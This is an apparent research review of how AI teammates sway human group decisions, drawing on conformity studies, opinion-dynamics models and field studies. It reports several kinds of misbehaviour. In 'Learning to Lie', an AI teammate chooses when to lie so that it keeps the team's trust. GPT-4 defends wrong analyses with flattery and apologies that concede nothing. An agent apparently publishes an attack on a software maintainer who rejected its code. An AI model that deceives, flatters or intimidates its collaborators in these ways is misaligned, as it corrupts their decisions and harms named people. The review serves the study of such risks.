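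The study offers even weaker evidence on whether people follow the same pattern. Twelve people qualified to play, each in a game with seven models. The villagers won 7 of 10 games with a human on their side, and the werewolves won 8 of 10 with a human on theirs. With so few games, the true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93% for the villagers and from 44% to 97% for the werewolves. People scored as more accommodating than the models on the questionnaire, so the werewolf result fits the pattern, but people being better at bluffing could also explain it. The experiment did not compare forceful people with accommodating ones, which a proper test would require.

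### Several AI agents against one person

Companies increasingly use several AI agents at once, and these agents may all disagree with the person working with them. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024), participants discussed social issues with either one agent or several that took the same side. Participants felt more social pressure with several agents, and their opinions moved further towards the agents' position. Several agents may also have offered more arguments than one, so social pressure may not explain all of the larger shift.

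Agreement among AI agents is stronger evidence when they reach their answers independently. Suppose each agent is right 80% of the time on questions with two possible answers, which is odds of 4 to 1. If three agents independently reach the same answer, the odds that it is right are 64 to 1 (4³). If the three are copies of one model and make the same mistakes, the odds stay at 4 to 1. People may easily mistake these copies for independent agents if they have different names and writing styles.

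The order in which agents agree may matter too. *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes an experiment in which one person chats with three agents and reports her opinion and confidence after each of four rounds. In the first condition, all three agents oppose her throughout. In the second, one opposes her and two support her. In the third, one opposes her at first and the others gradually join it. To her, good arguments seem to be winning over her supporters one by one, but an operator who controlled all the agents could stage this.

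People do not always give in to such pressure. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), participants reviewed nine exchanges from a group task, guessed whether each partner was a person or an AI, and rated how willing they would be to adopt what the partner had written. They resisted expressions they thought came from an AI, but were drawn to expressions similar to those the rest of the group was using. As the share of AI agents in a group rose, expressions became more alike and the pressure to conform grew.

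These opposing forces might help explain why earlier experiments with robots had different results. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) reviews several versions of Asch's conformity experiment in which robots gave the wrong answers. Brandstetter and colleagues found no significant conformity, but Salomons and colleagues found significant conformity using a different set-up. Vollmer and colleagues found that children conformed and adults tended to resist.

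Resistance to AI would protect a team only while people know where an argument came from. In the launch case, everyone knows which teammate is the AI, so the designer may discount what it writes. But once the product manager has repeated the AI's argument in his own words, she will hear it as a colleague's opinion.

### Shared resources and product development

An AI teammate can also influence people through its actions. According to *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), Flathmann and colleagues studied AI teammates that affected how a team used its shared resources, in either a fixed or a changing role. How people felt about this influence depended on their goals and motivations. According to the review, the study lacked measures that could fully show how the AI's influence affected the results.

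It also describes work by McNeese and colleagues, who compared all-human, mixed and all-AI teams of three in a simulation called NeoCITIES. All-human teams scored highest on team cognition (roughly, how well members share an understanding of their work), while teams with AI members were better at keeping track of the situation. The AI members had learned the task through reinforcement learning and could not communicate as people do, so these results are weak evidence about persuasion by current language models.

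Field experiments on AI at work mostly measure performance. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble worked on real product problems with or without AI, either alone or with a colleague. Individuals with AI did as well as teams without it. This result does not show whose ideas prevailed or whether the AI changed anyone's mind. But it gives companies a reason to replace human colleagues with AI, which leaves fewer people who might notice the AI's mistakes.

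### Five weeks with the same AI

Only one of these experiments followed the same teams for more than one session. *Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) studied 48 students in 17 teams, who worked with an AI called Alex Ivy for about ten minutes a week over five weeks. In nine teams, the AI challenged the group when members agreed too quickly. In the other eight, it invited quiet members to speak and acknowledged overlooked contributions, but it was not allowed to propose solutions. The AI ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and wrote at most about 30% of the messages.

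Students rated the supportive AI as less helpful in every session. Some called it a "yes-man" or an "annoying cheerleader". This is mildly encouraging, because participants in the one-to-one experiments on sycophancy could not tell when an AI was being too agreeable. People may notice flattery more easily when the AI flatters everyone in the same chat.

Students' trust in AI before the course did not predict how helpful they rated the AI. They rated it higher in sessions when it wrote more and lower when it wrote less. Nixon and colleagues interpret this as people adjusting their judgement to the AI's behaviour. But length is a poor guide to whether advice is right, and a team that judged an AI this way could come to trust it more just because it wrote more.

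Teams with the supportive AI at first rated their own collaboration lower than teams with the challenging one did, but by the end they rated it higher. The supportive AI may have slowly helped people work together. But the teams that rated it least helpful improved the most, so students may instead have bonded over how useless they found it. The researchers also changed both versions of the AI after the first session, which could have helped one more than the other.

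The study had no teams without an AI, so some of the improvement may have come simply from students working together for a few weeks. It also measured how students felt about their collaboration, not how much the AI changed their decisions. The students got to know Alex Ivy over five weeks, but it had no memory of them as individuals, so it could not learn which arguments worked on each student.

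## Models of influence in a team, and a test with a deceptive AI teammate

Experiments on teams usually compare people's answers before and after a discussion. Mathematical models describe how those answers might change during the discussion, as each member hears the others and adjusts. The models leave out nearly everything people say to one another, but researchers can use them to calculate how far one member who never changes its mind can shift the others' answers.

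### Averaging other people's opinions

Morris DeGroot, an American statistician, published the best-known of these models in 1974. Each member's opinion is a number, and each member gives a fixed weight to everyone's opinion, including her own. The weights add up to 1. In every round, her next opinion is the weighted average of everyone's present opinions:

x_i(t+1) = Σ_j w_ij·x_j(t).

Here x_j(t) is member j's opinion after t rounds, and w_ij is the weight that member i gives to it.

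Suppose three of the people in the launch case put the chance of a successful launch at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The AI says 0.9 and never moves. Each person gives a weight of 0.4 to her own opinion and 0.2 to that of each other member, including the AI. The person who began at 0.3 then moves to

0.4 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.48.

The other two move to 0.50 and 0.52, so the human mean rises from 0.40 to 0.50 in one round. Each further round closes a fifth of the remaining gap to 0.9. After t rounds the mean is 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.8ᵗ. It reaches about 0.74 after five rounds and approaches 0.9 as the rounds continue.

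The three people gave the AI no more weight than they gave one another. Its advantage comes entirely from never adjusting its own estimate. If it averaged opinions as the others do, all four would settle at 0.525, the plain average of their starting estimates. If the three people trusted the AI less, they would still end up at 0.9, only later. If each person gave the AI a weight of 0.02 and split the remaining 0.98 equally among the three humans, closing half the gap would take about 34 rounds instead of about three.

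The humans also agree with one another long before they agree with the AI. After two rounds, their estimates lie between 0.576 and 0.584, so someone who joined then could easily mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

### Holding on to a first opinion

People in DeGroot's model forget where they started, which is unrealistic. In 1990, Friedkin and Johnsen added an anchor to each person's first opinion. *Intransigence or compromise* (2026) gives their formula, which for one person is

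x_i(t+1) = (1 − θ_i)·Σ_j w_ij·x_j(t) + θ_i·x_i(0).

The number θ is a person's stubbornness. At 0 she has no anchor and behaves as in DeGroot's model, and at 1 she never moves, like the AI in the example. (Some papers, such as *Boundary-Value Friedkin-Johnsen Dynamics and Influence-Based Centralities on Networks* (2026), use openness to influence instead, so their 0 means complete stubbornness.)

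The table shows the human mean in the same example for three levels of human stubbornness.

| Rounds | No anchor (θ = 0) | Weak anchor (θ = 0.1) | Half weight on first opinion (θ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Eventually | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.48 |

At half weight, the three people also continue to disagree, with final estimates of about 0.43, 0.48 and 0.54. The AI's estimate accounts for one-sixth of their final mean, although each person gives it only a tenth of the weight in any one round. The rest of its influence is indirect, through colleagues who have also heard the AI and through each person's own earlier shifts. Someone who asked the designer how much attention she had paid to the AI would therefore underestimate its effect on her.

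Sticking to a first opinion protects a person's independent judgement only if they formed that opinion before hearing from the AI. Suppose the three people read the AI's analysis first, and it moves each of them halfway to 0.9, so that they start the discussion at 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70. With the same half weight on these first opinions, their mean settles at about 0.69 instead of 0.48. Their stubbornness now mostly preserves the AI's influence, which is the reason for collecting first judgements before the AI speaks.

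Even an independent judgement may weaken in a team that meets every week. *Wisdom of Crowds Effects under Antagonistic Interactions and Correlated Opinions* (2025) describes a version of the model in which people start each discussion with the opinions they held at the end of the last. If those opinions also become their new anchors, the mean in the half-weight example settles at 0.48 in the first meeting, 0.55 in the second and 0.70 in the fifth. Over enough meetings, the AI moves the mean as far as it would have if people had no anchors. This is only arithmetic, but it suggests that a single-session experiment could underestimate the influence of a persistent AI, unless people return to the opinions they held before the first meeting.

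*Opinion Dynamics* (2025), a survey of such models, instead treats the anchor as a private opinion that never changes, and the moving number as what the person says in public. On this reading, the designer might say 0.54 in the meeting and still believe 0.5. The AI would have changed the discussion without changing her mind, so a secret ballot could give a different result from a show of hands.

### What averaging leaves out

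The model with an anchor has some experimental support. *Countering Election Sway* (2025) cites a 2017 claim by Friedkin and Francesco Bullo that theirs is the only model of this kind that researchers have tested in a consistent series of experiments on people. Friedkin is not a neutral judge of his own model, and those experiments came before today's language models. The weights in the launch example are invented. The calculations show what follows if people average opinions in this way, and a real team would need its own measurements.

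The largest omission is the reasons people give for their estimates. In both models, an estimate of 0.9 has the same effect whether or not the AI attaches the test log, so neither model can distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation. The models also don't show whether moving towards 0.9 is a mistake. If the AI is right, the three people benefit from listening to it, and their anchors make them less accurate.

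The models also assume that everyone discusses a single fixed question, but an AI can change what the team talks about. In their team experiment, Riedl and colleagues found that people were significantly more likely to discuss an aspect of the task if the AI had just mentioned it. An AI that kept bringing up the market research could draw attention away from the older phones without giving its own estimate.

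An AI teammate can also influence a team by changing what its human members write. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) simulates networks in which an AI alters the opinions that some people express, as a writing assistant might. The average opinion in the network shifted towards the AI's bias. In the launch case, the product manager might ask the AI to tidy up a message, and the edited version might favour launching slightly more than he intended. His colleagues would then give it the same weight as his own opinion.

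Finally, real people change how much weight they give one another. *Expertise and confidence explain how social influence evolves along intellective tasks* (2020) studied human teams of four answering trivia questions, and estimated who influenced whom from each person's past performance and the text and timing of their messages. *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (2026) applied the Friedkin–Johnsen model to groups of language models, and the results suggested that models that seemed more confident had more influence. An AI that always sounds certain might therefore start with more weight than its record justifies.

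### Trust learned from a record

One way to let the weights change is to make them depend on how often each member has been right. Guo and Yang did this in 2021 for one person working with one machine. They described trust by a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each value between 0 and 1 is for an unknown rate, such as how often an adviser gives right answers:

trust ~ Beta(1 + w_s·n_s, 1 + w_f·n_f).

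Here n_s and n_f are the numbers of right and wrong answers so far, and w_s and w_f measure how strongly the person reacts to each. The mean of a Beta distribution is its first parameter divided by the sum of its two parameters. Mean trust is therefore 1/2 before any answers.

Suppose a person reacts equally to right and wrong answers, with both weights set to 1. After 8 right answers and 2 wrong ones, her mean trust is 9/12, or 0.75. Three more errors lower it to 9/15, or 0.60. If she reacts twice as strongly to errors, her mean trust is 0.64 after the first 10 answers and 0.45 after all 13.

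A long record makes trust slow to change. After the forty accurate answers to routine questions imagined earlier, mean trust with equal weights is 41/42, or 0.98. If the AI then misleads the team about the launch and someone finds out, trust falls only to 41/43, or 0.95, because the formula counts the most important answer of the year the same as one about the meeting schedule. If nobody finds out, the misleading answer may count as a success.

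People do seem to weigh some errors more heavily than others. *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making* (2023) found that people's trust in an AI and reliance on it fell especially sharply when it was wrong on tasks they felt sure about. This helps people catch gross failures, but it helps less on the questions where a team most wants advice, because nobody feels sure enough to be surprised by a wrong answer.

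### An AI teammate that chose when to mislead

In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) gave an AI teammate a model of how people's trust would change and let it use the model against them. Unlike the cooperative AI teammates in most team experiments, this one had the covert goal of lowering the team's score.

The researchers, at the University of California, Santa Barbara, recruited 75 students and put them in 25 teams of three. Each team played 25 rounds of trivia. In every round, the students chose the question's difficulty, answered it individually and said how confident they were. They then saw the AI's answer, discussed the question by text, and divided "influence points" among themselves and the AI. Finally, they learned the right answer.

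The team scored the points its members had given to whoever was right. If a student gave 40 of her 100 points to the AI and the AI was wrong, the team lost those 40 points. The students therefore had to judge whom to trust on each question to do well, and the researchers could use the points to track the AI's influence over time.

For the first 10 rounds, the AI played honestly with an accuracy of 75%. In each of the last 15 rounds, it decided whether to give a right or wrong answer by weighing the immediate damage against the trust it would lose. When it misled the team, it could side with a student who had a good record but was wrong that round. The students would then see two apparently independent sources agreeing.

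The AI came in two versions, which differed in how they predicted trust. The psychological version used Guo and Yang's Beta distribution, extended to a team. It allowed people to react differently to the AI than to one another, and it scaled each person's trust in herself and her teammates so that the shares added up to 1. Because of this scaling, the AI's influence can fall less than trust in it does. If a person's trust in herself and in each of her two human teammates is 0.5, and her trust in the AI falls from 0.75 to 0.60, the AI's share falls only from 33% to 29%. The learned version used a small neural network that the researchers had trained on records of how people divided their points.

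### How much damage it did

In the 13 teams that played with the learned version, scores fell significantly in the last 15 rounds (p below 0.01, meaning chance alone would produce a drop this large less than 1% of the time). Scores also fell in the 12 teams with the psychological version, but this could be due to chance (p = 0.12). With so few teams, the second result does not show that the psychological version was harmless. The two versions differed significantly (p below 0.05).

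Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) presented a later version of the paper at ICLR, a major machine learning conference. It still concludes that both versions of the AI can harm a team, but its assessment of the psychological model as a predictor changed. In the 2025 paper, that model predicted how students would divide their points less accurately than assuming equal shares. The 2026 paper says that it "does not lag too far behind" the learned model. According to a second-hand summary on the website Paper Notes, the 2026 paper has the same 25 teams and the same p-values, and team scores fell by 24% with the learned version of the AI and 15% with the psychological one.

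The drop probably overstates the harm done by lying, because it is measured against rounds in which the team had a good adviser. The 2025 paper breaks down accuracy for 150 questions from the honest rounds, and the figures imply that students were right only about 42% of the time. If a team split its points equally among three such students and an AI that was right 75% of the time, about 50% of its points would go to right answers. If the AI fell silent, that share would drop to 42%, a relative loss of about 16%. If the AI was always wrong, the share would drop to about 32%, a relative loss of 37%.

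A fall of 24% could therefore come mostly from losing the help of an accurate AI, and less from its misleading answers. This is a rough estimate, because real teams did not split their points equally. Teams whose AI went silent after round 10, or stayed honest throughout, would have allowed a better one. Harder questions do not seem to explain the fall, since the students chose a similar mix of difficulties in both parts of the game and their own accuracy rose slightly, to about 45%.

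### Learning too late

The students did notice that something was wrong. Under the learned version, they gave fewer and fewer points to whichever answer the AI had chosen (p < 0.001 for the trend). But Musaffar and colleagues conclude that people learned to distrust the AI only after it had done significant harm. This fits the Beta model, in which trust falls only after errors. It also resembles the quiz experiment in which people became harder for Claude to mislead after it had argued against answers they were sure of.

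As the students lost trust in the AI, they did not clearly give more points to the best player on their team or fewer to the worst. The researchers suggest that people may be slow to judge one another, or that the students were too similar in ability to tell apart. The AI may also have damaged the best player's reputation by agreeing with him when he was wrong. If so, switching off a deceptive AI would not immediately repair the team, because its members would still misjudge each other's abilities.

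The students also relied on the AI more when the questions were harder. This was sensible during the honest rounds, when the AI knew far more than they did, so their early trust in it was not necessarily automation bias. However, the trust an adviser gains by being useful also makes people easier to mislead.

One transcript shows that the AI could influence its teammates while saying very little. In the fourth round, while the AI was still honest, two students had answered Berkshire, and the third student and the AI had answered Hertfordshire. One of the first two admitted having no idea, then guessed Hertfordshire "only because AI" had chosen it. The other soon leaned towards Hertfordshire too. The student who had agreed with the AI from the start rated her confidence at 2 out of 7 before the discussion and 4 after it, although nobody had offered a fact about either county.

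### Whether another AI would have noticed

The researchers also gave four language models the record of each game and asked them to divide the points themselves. The models saw who had been right in earlier rounds, the current answers and the students' chat, but not the questions, because they might have seen those in training. In the instructions, the researchers warned the models that a teammate might be giving wrong answers on purpose.

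All four models still scored significantly worse when the AI was misleading the team. DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better than the students over the whole game, and the other three did slightly worse. Scores fell most for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which both write out their reasoning before answering, partly because they had done well in the honest rounds. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the result is weak evidence of how well a current model would do. But it is consistent with what Kraidia and colleagues found in debates between models, where simple warnings did not reliably help.

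GPT-4o mini scored notably higher when it could read the chat as well as the record of right and wrong answers. People presumably reveal in conversation whether they know something or are guessing, which a trust score based only on past results leaves out.

### From trivia to a product launch

The AI in *Learning to Lie* chose answers but did not argue for them, invent evidence, reply to objections or write privately to anyone. The experiment therefore tests reliance on a deceptive adviser and provides little evidence about persuasive language. A deceptive AI that could also argue might do more damage, since explaining away its mistakes may keep its colleagues' trust for longer, but its arguments might also give people something to check. Nobody has tested this in the same game.

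Feedback was also immediate. After every round, the students and the AI learned who had been right, and the AI needed this information to predict trust. Few teams at work get such feedback. The researchers call this a major limitation and say that it and others make the attack "largely ineffective in real-world scenarios". But they also suggest that the harm could be greater where people do not get immediate feedback. Both claims are plausible. Without clear results, an AI would find it harder to calculate when it could mislead its colleagues without losing too much trust, but they would also be less likely to notice that it had misled them.

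In the launch case, the five people must decide on Thursday and will learn nothing about the result before Monday. An AI whose covert goal concerned only this decision would need to mislead them only once, so it would not have to manage their trust over 15 rounds.

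## Observations of professionals at work and of deployed agents

Musaffar and colleagues built their AI teammate to mislead people. To find out whether a model pressures people when no experimenter has told it to, researchers have to observe more ordinary use. Some of the most detailed observations are of management consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), who used GPT-4 in June 2023 on a task it tended to get wrong.

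The consultants were part of a larger randomised experiment, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, in which 758 consultants worked alone on realistic business tasks. For the hard task, they received financial data and interviews from a fictitious clothing company and had to write a memo to the chief executive, recommending one of its brands for investment and arguing for their choice.

Of the 129 consultants without AI, 84% chose the right brand, compared with 71% of the 119 who had GPT-4 and 60% of the 125 who had GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. The difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance, but together they were 19 percentage points less likely to choose correctly than the group without AI. Yet their work scored higher for coherence, averaging 6.90 and 7.33, compared with 5.86 without AI. A chief executive who saw only the memos would have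 received more wrong recommendations, in more coherent writing that gave less reason to doubt them.

### How GPT-4 answered people who checked its work

Several of the researchers later studied the chat logs to see what happened when consultants questioned GPT-4's analysis (*GenAI as a Power Persuader*, a working paper by Steven Randazzo, Katherine Kellogg, Hila Lifshitz, Karim Lakhani and two colleagues). GPT-4 often defended its answer instead of correcting it, according to Walsh's article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

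They sorted the tactics in GPT-4's replies under Aristotle's three kinds of appeal:

- **Credibility (ethos).** GPT-4 apologised for errors while making them seem minor, displayed its calculations, or blamed the consultant. One reply read, "I apologize for the confusion — it seems you did not provide any financial data".
- **Logic (logos).** It added comparisons and precise-looking figures, and reframed the analysis in ways that supported the same conclusion.
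- **Emotion (pathos).** It echoed the consultant's wording, wrote about what "we" were doing, and offered praise. State of AI, a consultant's website that counts 14 tactics in the study, quotes the compliment "Your sharp eye for detail is precisely what makes this collaboration so effective".

Walsh describes a three-step escalation. GPT-4 first produced more statistics to support its recommendation. If the consultant persisted, it turned to apologies, flattery and assurances of effort. After further questions, it used a wider mix of all three appeals.

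State of AI describes a typical exchange in which a consultant points out an inconsistency and GPT-4 apologises and seems to concede the point. It then restates its reasoning with new supporting data and makes the same recommendation. In the launch case, the designer might ask why the AI's summary leaves out older phones. The AI could praise her question, add a table of failed payments by region, and recommend Monday again without telling her anything about the phones.

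Some of the tactics on the list are a normal part of arguing. Someone who asks an adviser to justify a figure has asked for more data, and an adviser who is right should not give in just because someone objects. Downes (2026), a critic of the study, argues that language models imitate how people respond when told to validate an answer, and that a business student might also defend his approach against a professor. This is a fair objection to treating every tactic on the list as manipulation. An apology that changes nothing is harder to defend, because it can leave the consultant falsely believing that the model has reconsidered.

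Downes also doubts that the business case has a correct answer. This is less worrying because 84% of people working without AI chose the brand counted as correct, and so many people would be unlikely to choose the same brand independently if the evidence did not favour it.

### How many consultants the study covers

Published accounts give different sizes for the study. Walsh reports 72 consultants and 4,339 prompts (messages to the model). Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, reports 244 consultants. Skills4Good AI's *Is AI Persuasion Bombing You?* also reports 244 consultants, along with 132 attempts to validate GPT-4's output. These figures are consistent if they count different things.

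| Figure | What it probably counts |
|---|---|
| 244 consultants | Everyone who did the hard task with GPT-4 (119 + 125) |
| 72 consultants | Those among the 244 who tried to check or dispute its output |
| 132 attempts | The checks and objections that these 72 people made |
| 4,339 prompts | All the messages that the 244 people sent |

The last row differs from Walsh's account, which links the 4,339 prompts to the 72 consultants. That would be about 60 prompts each. Consultants with GPT-4 spent an average of about 28 minutes on the task, so they would have had to send more than two prompts a minute while also reading the replies and writing a memo. If the prompts came from 244 people, each sent about 18, which is much more believable.

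If this reading is right, the evidence for persuasion bombing comes from 132 attempts, fewer than two per person. Each of the 72 consultants made at least one, which leaves 60 more, so at most 30 consultants could have made three or more. The evidence for the third step of the escalation may therefore come from a small number of conversations, although a single attempt could have run over several messages.

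Skills4Good AI, which sells courses on checking AI output, also claims that the pattern held in all 132 attempts "without exception". Walsh says only that it happened often. Walsh's weaker claim is safer, because it would be surprising if GPT-4 had never corrected itself.

### Whether the arguments changed anyone's decision

The analysis of tactics describes what GPT-4 wrote, so it is closer to a measure of manipulative propensity than of persuasive efficacy. Walsh gives no figure for how many consultants dropped a correct objection after GPT-4 answered it, and mentions no comparison group. Randazzo told him that people end up persuaded, or "just simply beaten down enough", to accept the output. The summary of *Validating LLM Output?*, the researchers' article for managers in MIT Sloan Management Review, says more cautiously that floods of unrequested data "could" lead people to override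 their expert judgement.

There is some evidence that this happened. Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues (2026) report in *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*, a column about the same experiment, that GPT-4's confident justifications sometimes convinced consultants of wrong answers, even when the consultants had asked it to check its own work. They do not say how many consultants this happened to.

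The larger experiment had a control group and measured decisions, but it tested the overall effect of access to GPT-4, not the separate effect of GPT-4 defending its answers. About 84 of the 244 consultants with GPT-4 recommended the wrong brand. At the error rate of those without it, about 39 would have, so GPT-4 seems to have caused roughly 45 extra errors. But if only 72 people questioned its output, the other 172 could have made all 45 of those errors by accepting its first answer.

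Separating the two explanations would require a further experiment that randomly assigned consultants with doubts either to raise them with GPT-4 or to check the source documents themselves. It would also help to know how GPT-4 replied when its recommendation was right. If it apologised, flattered and added tables just as often then, these tactics would be part of its general style. They could still make a wrong answer harder to reject, but they would not show that GPT-4 defends wrong answers more strongly than right ones.

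GPT-4 was the most capable model available at the time of the experiment, but it is now more than three years old. A newer model might recommend the right brand at first and have no error to defend, so repeating the study would require a task that the newer model gets wrong. Ferrazzi and Smith suggest in *AI doesn't just make mistakes. It defends them* that better models may also be better at defending weak conclusions. The experiments on political persuasion make this plausible, because the newer models in them could produce dozens of checkable claims in one conversation. Whether professionals are now more or less likely to accept a wrong answer depends on whether the models' accuracy has improved faster than their skill in argument.

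### How a model can flatter people without giving way

The consultants' experience seems to conflict with the research on sycophancy, because one might expect a sycophantic model to abandon its recommendation as soon as a consultant objected.

A model can agree with a person without changing its conclusion. Walsh quotes GPT-4 telling a consultant, "You are correct in your assessment". A model can easily accept a criticism of one figure, praise the person who noticed it, and then recommend the same brand on other grounds. This still counts as sycophancy if the praise makes a wrong answer easier to accept.

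The form of the objection may also matter. If the designer writes, "I think we should wait two weeks", a sycophantic AI can please her by switching to her view. If she asks, "Are you sure about these numbers?", she hasn't given the AI another answer to agree with, and she may even seem to want reassurance. State of AI reports that the BCG consultants used both approaches, and lists fact-checking, exposing inconsistencies and pushing back with alternatives. If this explanation is right, GPT-4 should have given way more often when consultants offered an alternative. The researchers could test this by comparing the three kinds of objection separately in the logs.

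A third possibility is that training on people's approval rewards both habits. A reply that apologises and then presents a fuller analysis may please a rater more than a bare "I was wrong", because it is polite and looks competent. Lifshitz blames GPT-4's design, which she says favours "adoption and stickiness". The chat logs cannot confirm this because they do not show which replies the model's training rewarded.

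A teammate can do harm by giving in to a mistaken objection or by rejecting a sound one. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) therefore tests models under both misleading and corrective pressure. Testing only one would favour either models that never admit an error or models that agree with everyone.

### How often professionals defer to AI

Candelon and colleagues also used the logs to sort the 244 consultants by how they worked. About 60% were "cyborgs", who went back and forth with GPT-4 throughout the task. Another 14% were "centaurs", who used it for selected parts and kept control of the analysis. The other 27% were "self-automators", who handed over whole stretches of work and accepted the output with few or no changes. (The percentages are rounded.) The self-automators were skilled professionals who knew someone was evaluating their performance.

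Centaurs were the most likely to choose the right brand. Candelon and colleagues attribute this to the centaurs keeping control of the analysis. But consultants chose their own way of working, and those who already understood the problem may have felt less need for help. If so, their knowledge would explain both their method and their accuracy. There were also only about 34 centaurs.

The 27% includes consultants who never worked out an answer of their own and so had no judgement to override. It is therefore not the share of professionals who defer to AI against their own judgement. It may also miss people who deferred after a long argument. Candelon and colleagues point out that someone who accepts the first draft and someone who accepts the tenth can look identical in a company's records of how often staff accept or edit AI output.

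The experiment gives a rough estimate of how many consultants GPT-4 led astray, meaning those who were wrong with it but would have been right without it. Because consultants were assigned at random, about 84% of those who used GPT-4 would have been right alone, but only 65% were right with it. GPT-4 therefore led at least 19% of them astray, and at most the 35% who were wrong. If it also corrected some who would have been wrong alone, it must have misled more than 19% to produce the same drop. These limits ignore sampling error, and they apply to a task that the researchers chose because GPT-4 did badly on it. On tasks within its abilities, GPT-4 improved the consultants' work.

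Even this estimate does not measure how many people had the right answer and then gave it up. Researchers could survey workers about that, but people may not remember what they thought before they read the AI's analysis, and may not want to admit that they backed down. Records would be more useful if workers wrote down a provisional answer before consulting the AI. In the launch case, if the designer had recommended waiting in a dated note before she read the AI's summary, the records would show any later change of mind.

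### Agents that put pressure on software maintainers

The consultants had to start each exchange with GPT-4, but AI agents, which take a series of actions with little supervision, can contact people first. The best-known case of an agent apparently putting social pressure on a collaborator occurred in February 2026 in an open-source software project, where strangers propose changes to shared code and volunteer maintainers decide which to accept.

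*An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Willison, 2026) reports that an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. The proposal answered a request that the project had labelled "Good first issue". Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, closed it under a policy requiring human contribution, according to Actuarial Review's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*. The account responded with a link to a blog post attacking him.

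The post, which appeared under the name MJ Rathbun, went beyond the merits of the code and criticised Shambaugh's character. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* quotes the post's claim that Shambaugh had "decided that AI agents aren’t welcome contributors", and reports that it accused him of gatekeeping. According to the news site The Decoder, the agent had also researched his background. Criticising him publicly by name made it personally riskier to refuse a contribution, both for him and for any maintainer who read about it.

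This was closer to intimidation than to the manipulation in the launch case, because it wasn't subtle. It resembles the private message that played on the designer's embarrassment, except that anyone online could read it. An AI teammate could do something similar on a smaller scale by posting in the company's main channel that a named person was delaying the launch. It would also know more about that person than an outsider could find online.

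It is uncertain who was behind the post. Willison believed the account was running on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model act on a user's behalf, and judged it autonomous enough to have responded by itself. The Decoder also treats the agent's actions as independent. 404 Media more cautiously calls it an "alleged" agent, noting that much of the supposed AI behaviour on Moltbook, a social network for such agents, was clearly people pretending. The AI Incident Database, a public record of harms involving AI, lists the deployer as unknown. CoClaw's unsigned *Scott Shambaugh and the PR Rejection That Became a Reputation Attack* remarks on how long an accountable owner took to appear, which implies that one eventually did.

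Knowing who owned the agent would not settle who decided to attack Shambaugh. The owner could have written the post, told the agent to write it, or given the agent a combative personality and left it to run. The agent could also have produced the attack without any such encouragement. Shambaugh suffered the same attack in each case, but only the last two would be much evidence of what agents do unsupervised. The Decoder reports his view that the incident makes theoretical AI risks real. The harm to him was real, but it remains doubtful whether the AI acted on its own initiative.

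The UK AI Security Institute reported another case in August 2026, in which an agent used false identities to pressure an open-source maintainer, who refused.

Cases like these can show that a behavior is possible, but they give little idea of how common it is. Two attacks among a thousand refused contributions would be a rate of 0.2%, while two among a million would be 0.0002%. Choosing between such figures requires knowing how many agent contributions maintainers refuse. Press reports can't be used to count cases, because one case can produce several reports. The AI Incident Database holds six on the matplotlib case alone, including Shambaugh's own follow-up posts.

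Counting known cases could also understate the problem. Shambaugh knew that someone had attacked him, and a public quarrel between a programmer and an apparent AI agent was bound to attract attention. A maintainer who accepted poor code because three friendly users had asked for it might never find out that one agent ran all three, and would have nothing to report. The designer would also have nothing to report if a polite, well-documented reply had persuaded her to drop a sound objection.

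## How to measure an AI teammate's influence

Researchers can detect influence that nobody reports, but only if each team member privately records her judgement before the AI contributes. They also need her judgement afterwards, the correct answer, a comparison team without the AI, and a follow-up some weeks later to see whether the effect lasted.

The comparison team matters because people also change their minds when they reread documents or listen to colleagues. If average support for the launch rises from 40 to 55 out of 100 in teams with an AI, and from 40 to 48 in teams without one, the AI's effect is 7 points, not 15. Both kinds of team should have the same number of people, which was not the case in several of the earlier team experiments.

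At work, the correct answer is usually the hardest of these to get. A successful launch doesn't prove that the team was right to approve it, because a reckless decision can turn out well by luck. Researchers can write cases whose documents support one answer, as in the BCG experiment. They can also have experts read every document, but not the AI's advice, and judge what the evidence supported.

Some decisions have no correct answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes this point about personal and moral advice, and cites earlier evidence that people scrutinise an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion. For decisions without a correct answer, researchers could show each person everything the AI had read and ask whether they would still make the same decision. If people who had worked with the AI changed their minds much more often than people in the comparison teams,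 the AI had probably given them a distorted picture.

Asking people how much they rely on an AI is easier but much less accurate. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI and how often they followed its advice. Self-reports therefore accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

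### Two rates of reliance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, propose two measures that use a person's first answer. They leave out cases where the AI agrees with that answer, because an unchanged answer then gives no clue whether she relied on the AI or on herself. The remaining cases are disagreements in which one of the two is right:

relative AI reliance = (began wrong, AI right, ended right) / (began wrong, AI right)

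relative self-reliance = (began right, AI wrong, ended right) / (began right, AI wrong)

One measure of an AI teammate's influence is the share of people with a wrong initial answer who switch to the AI's right one. Another is the share of people with a right initial answer who keep it when the AI gives a wrong one. Ideally, both would be 1.

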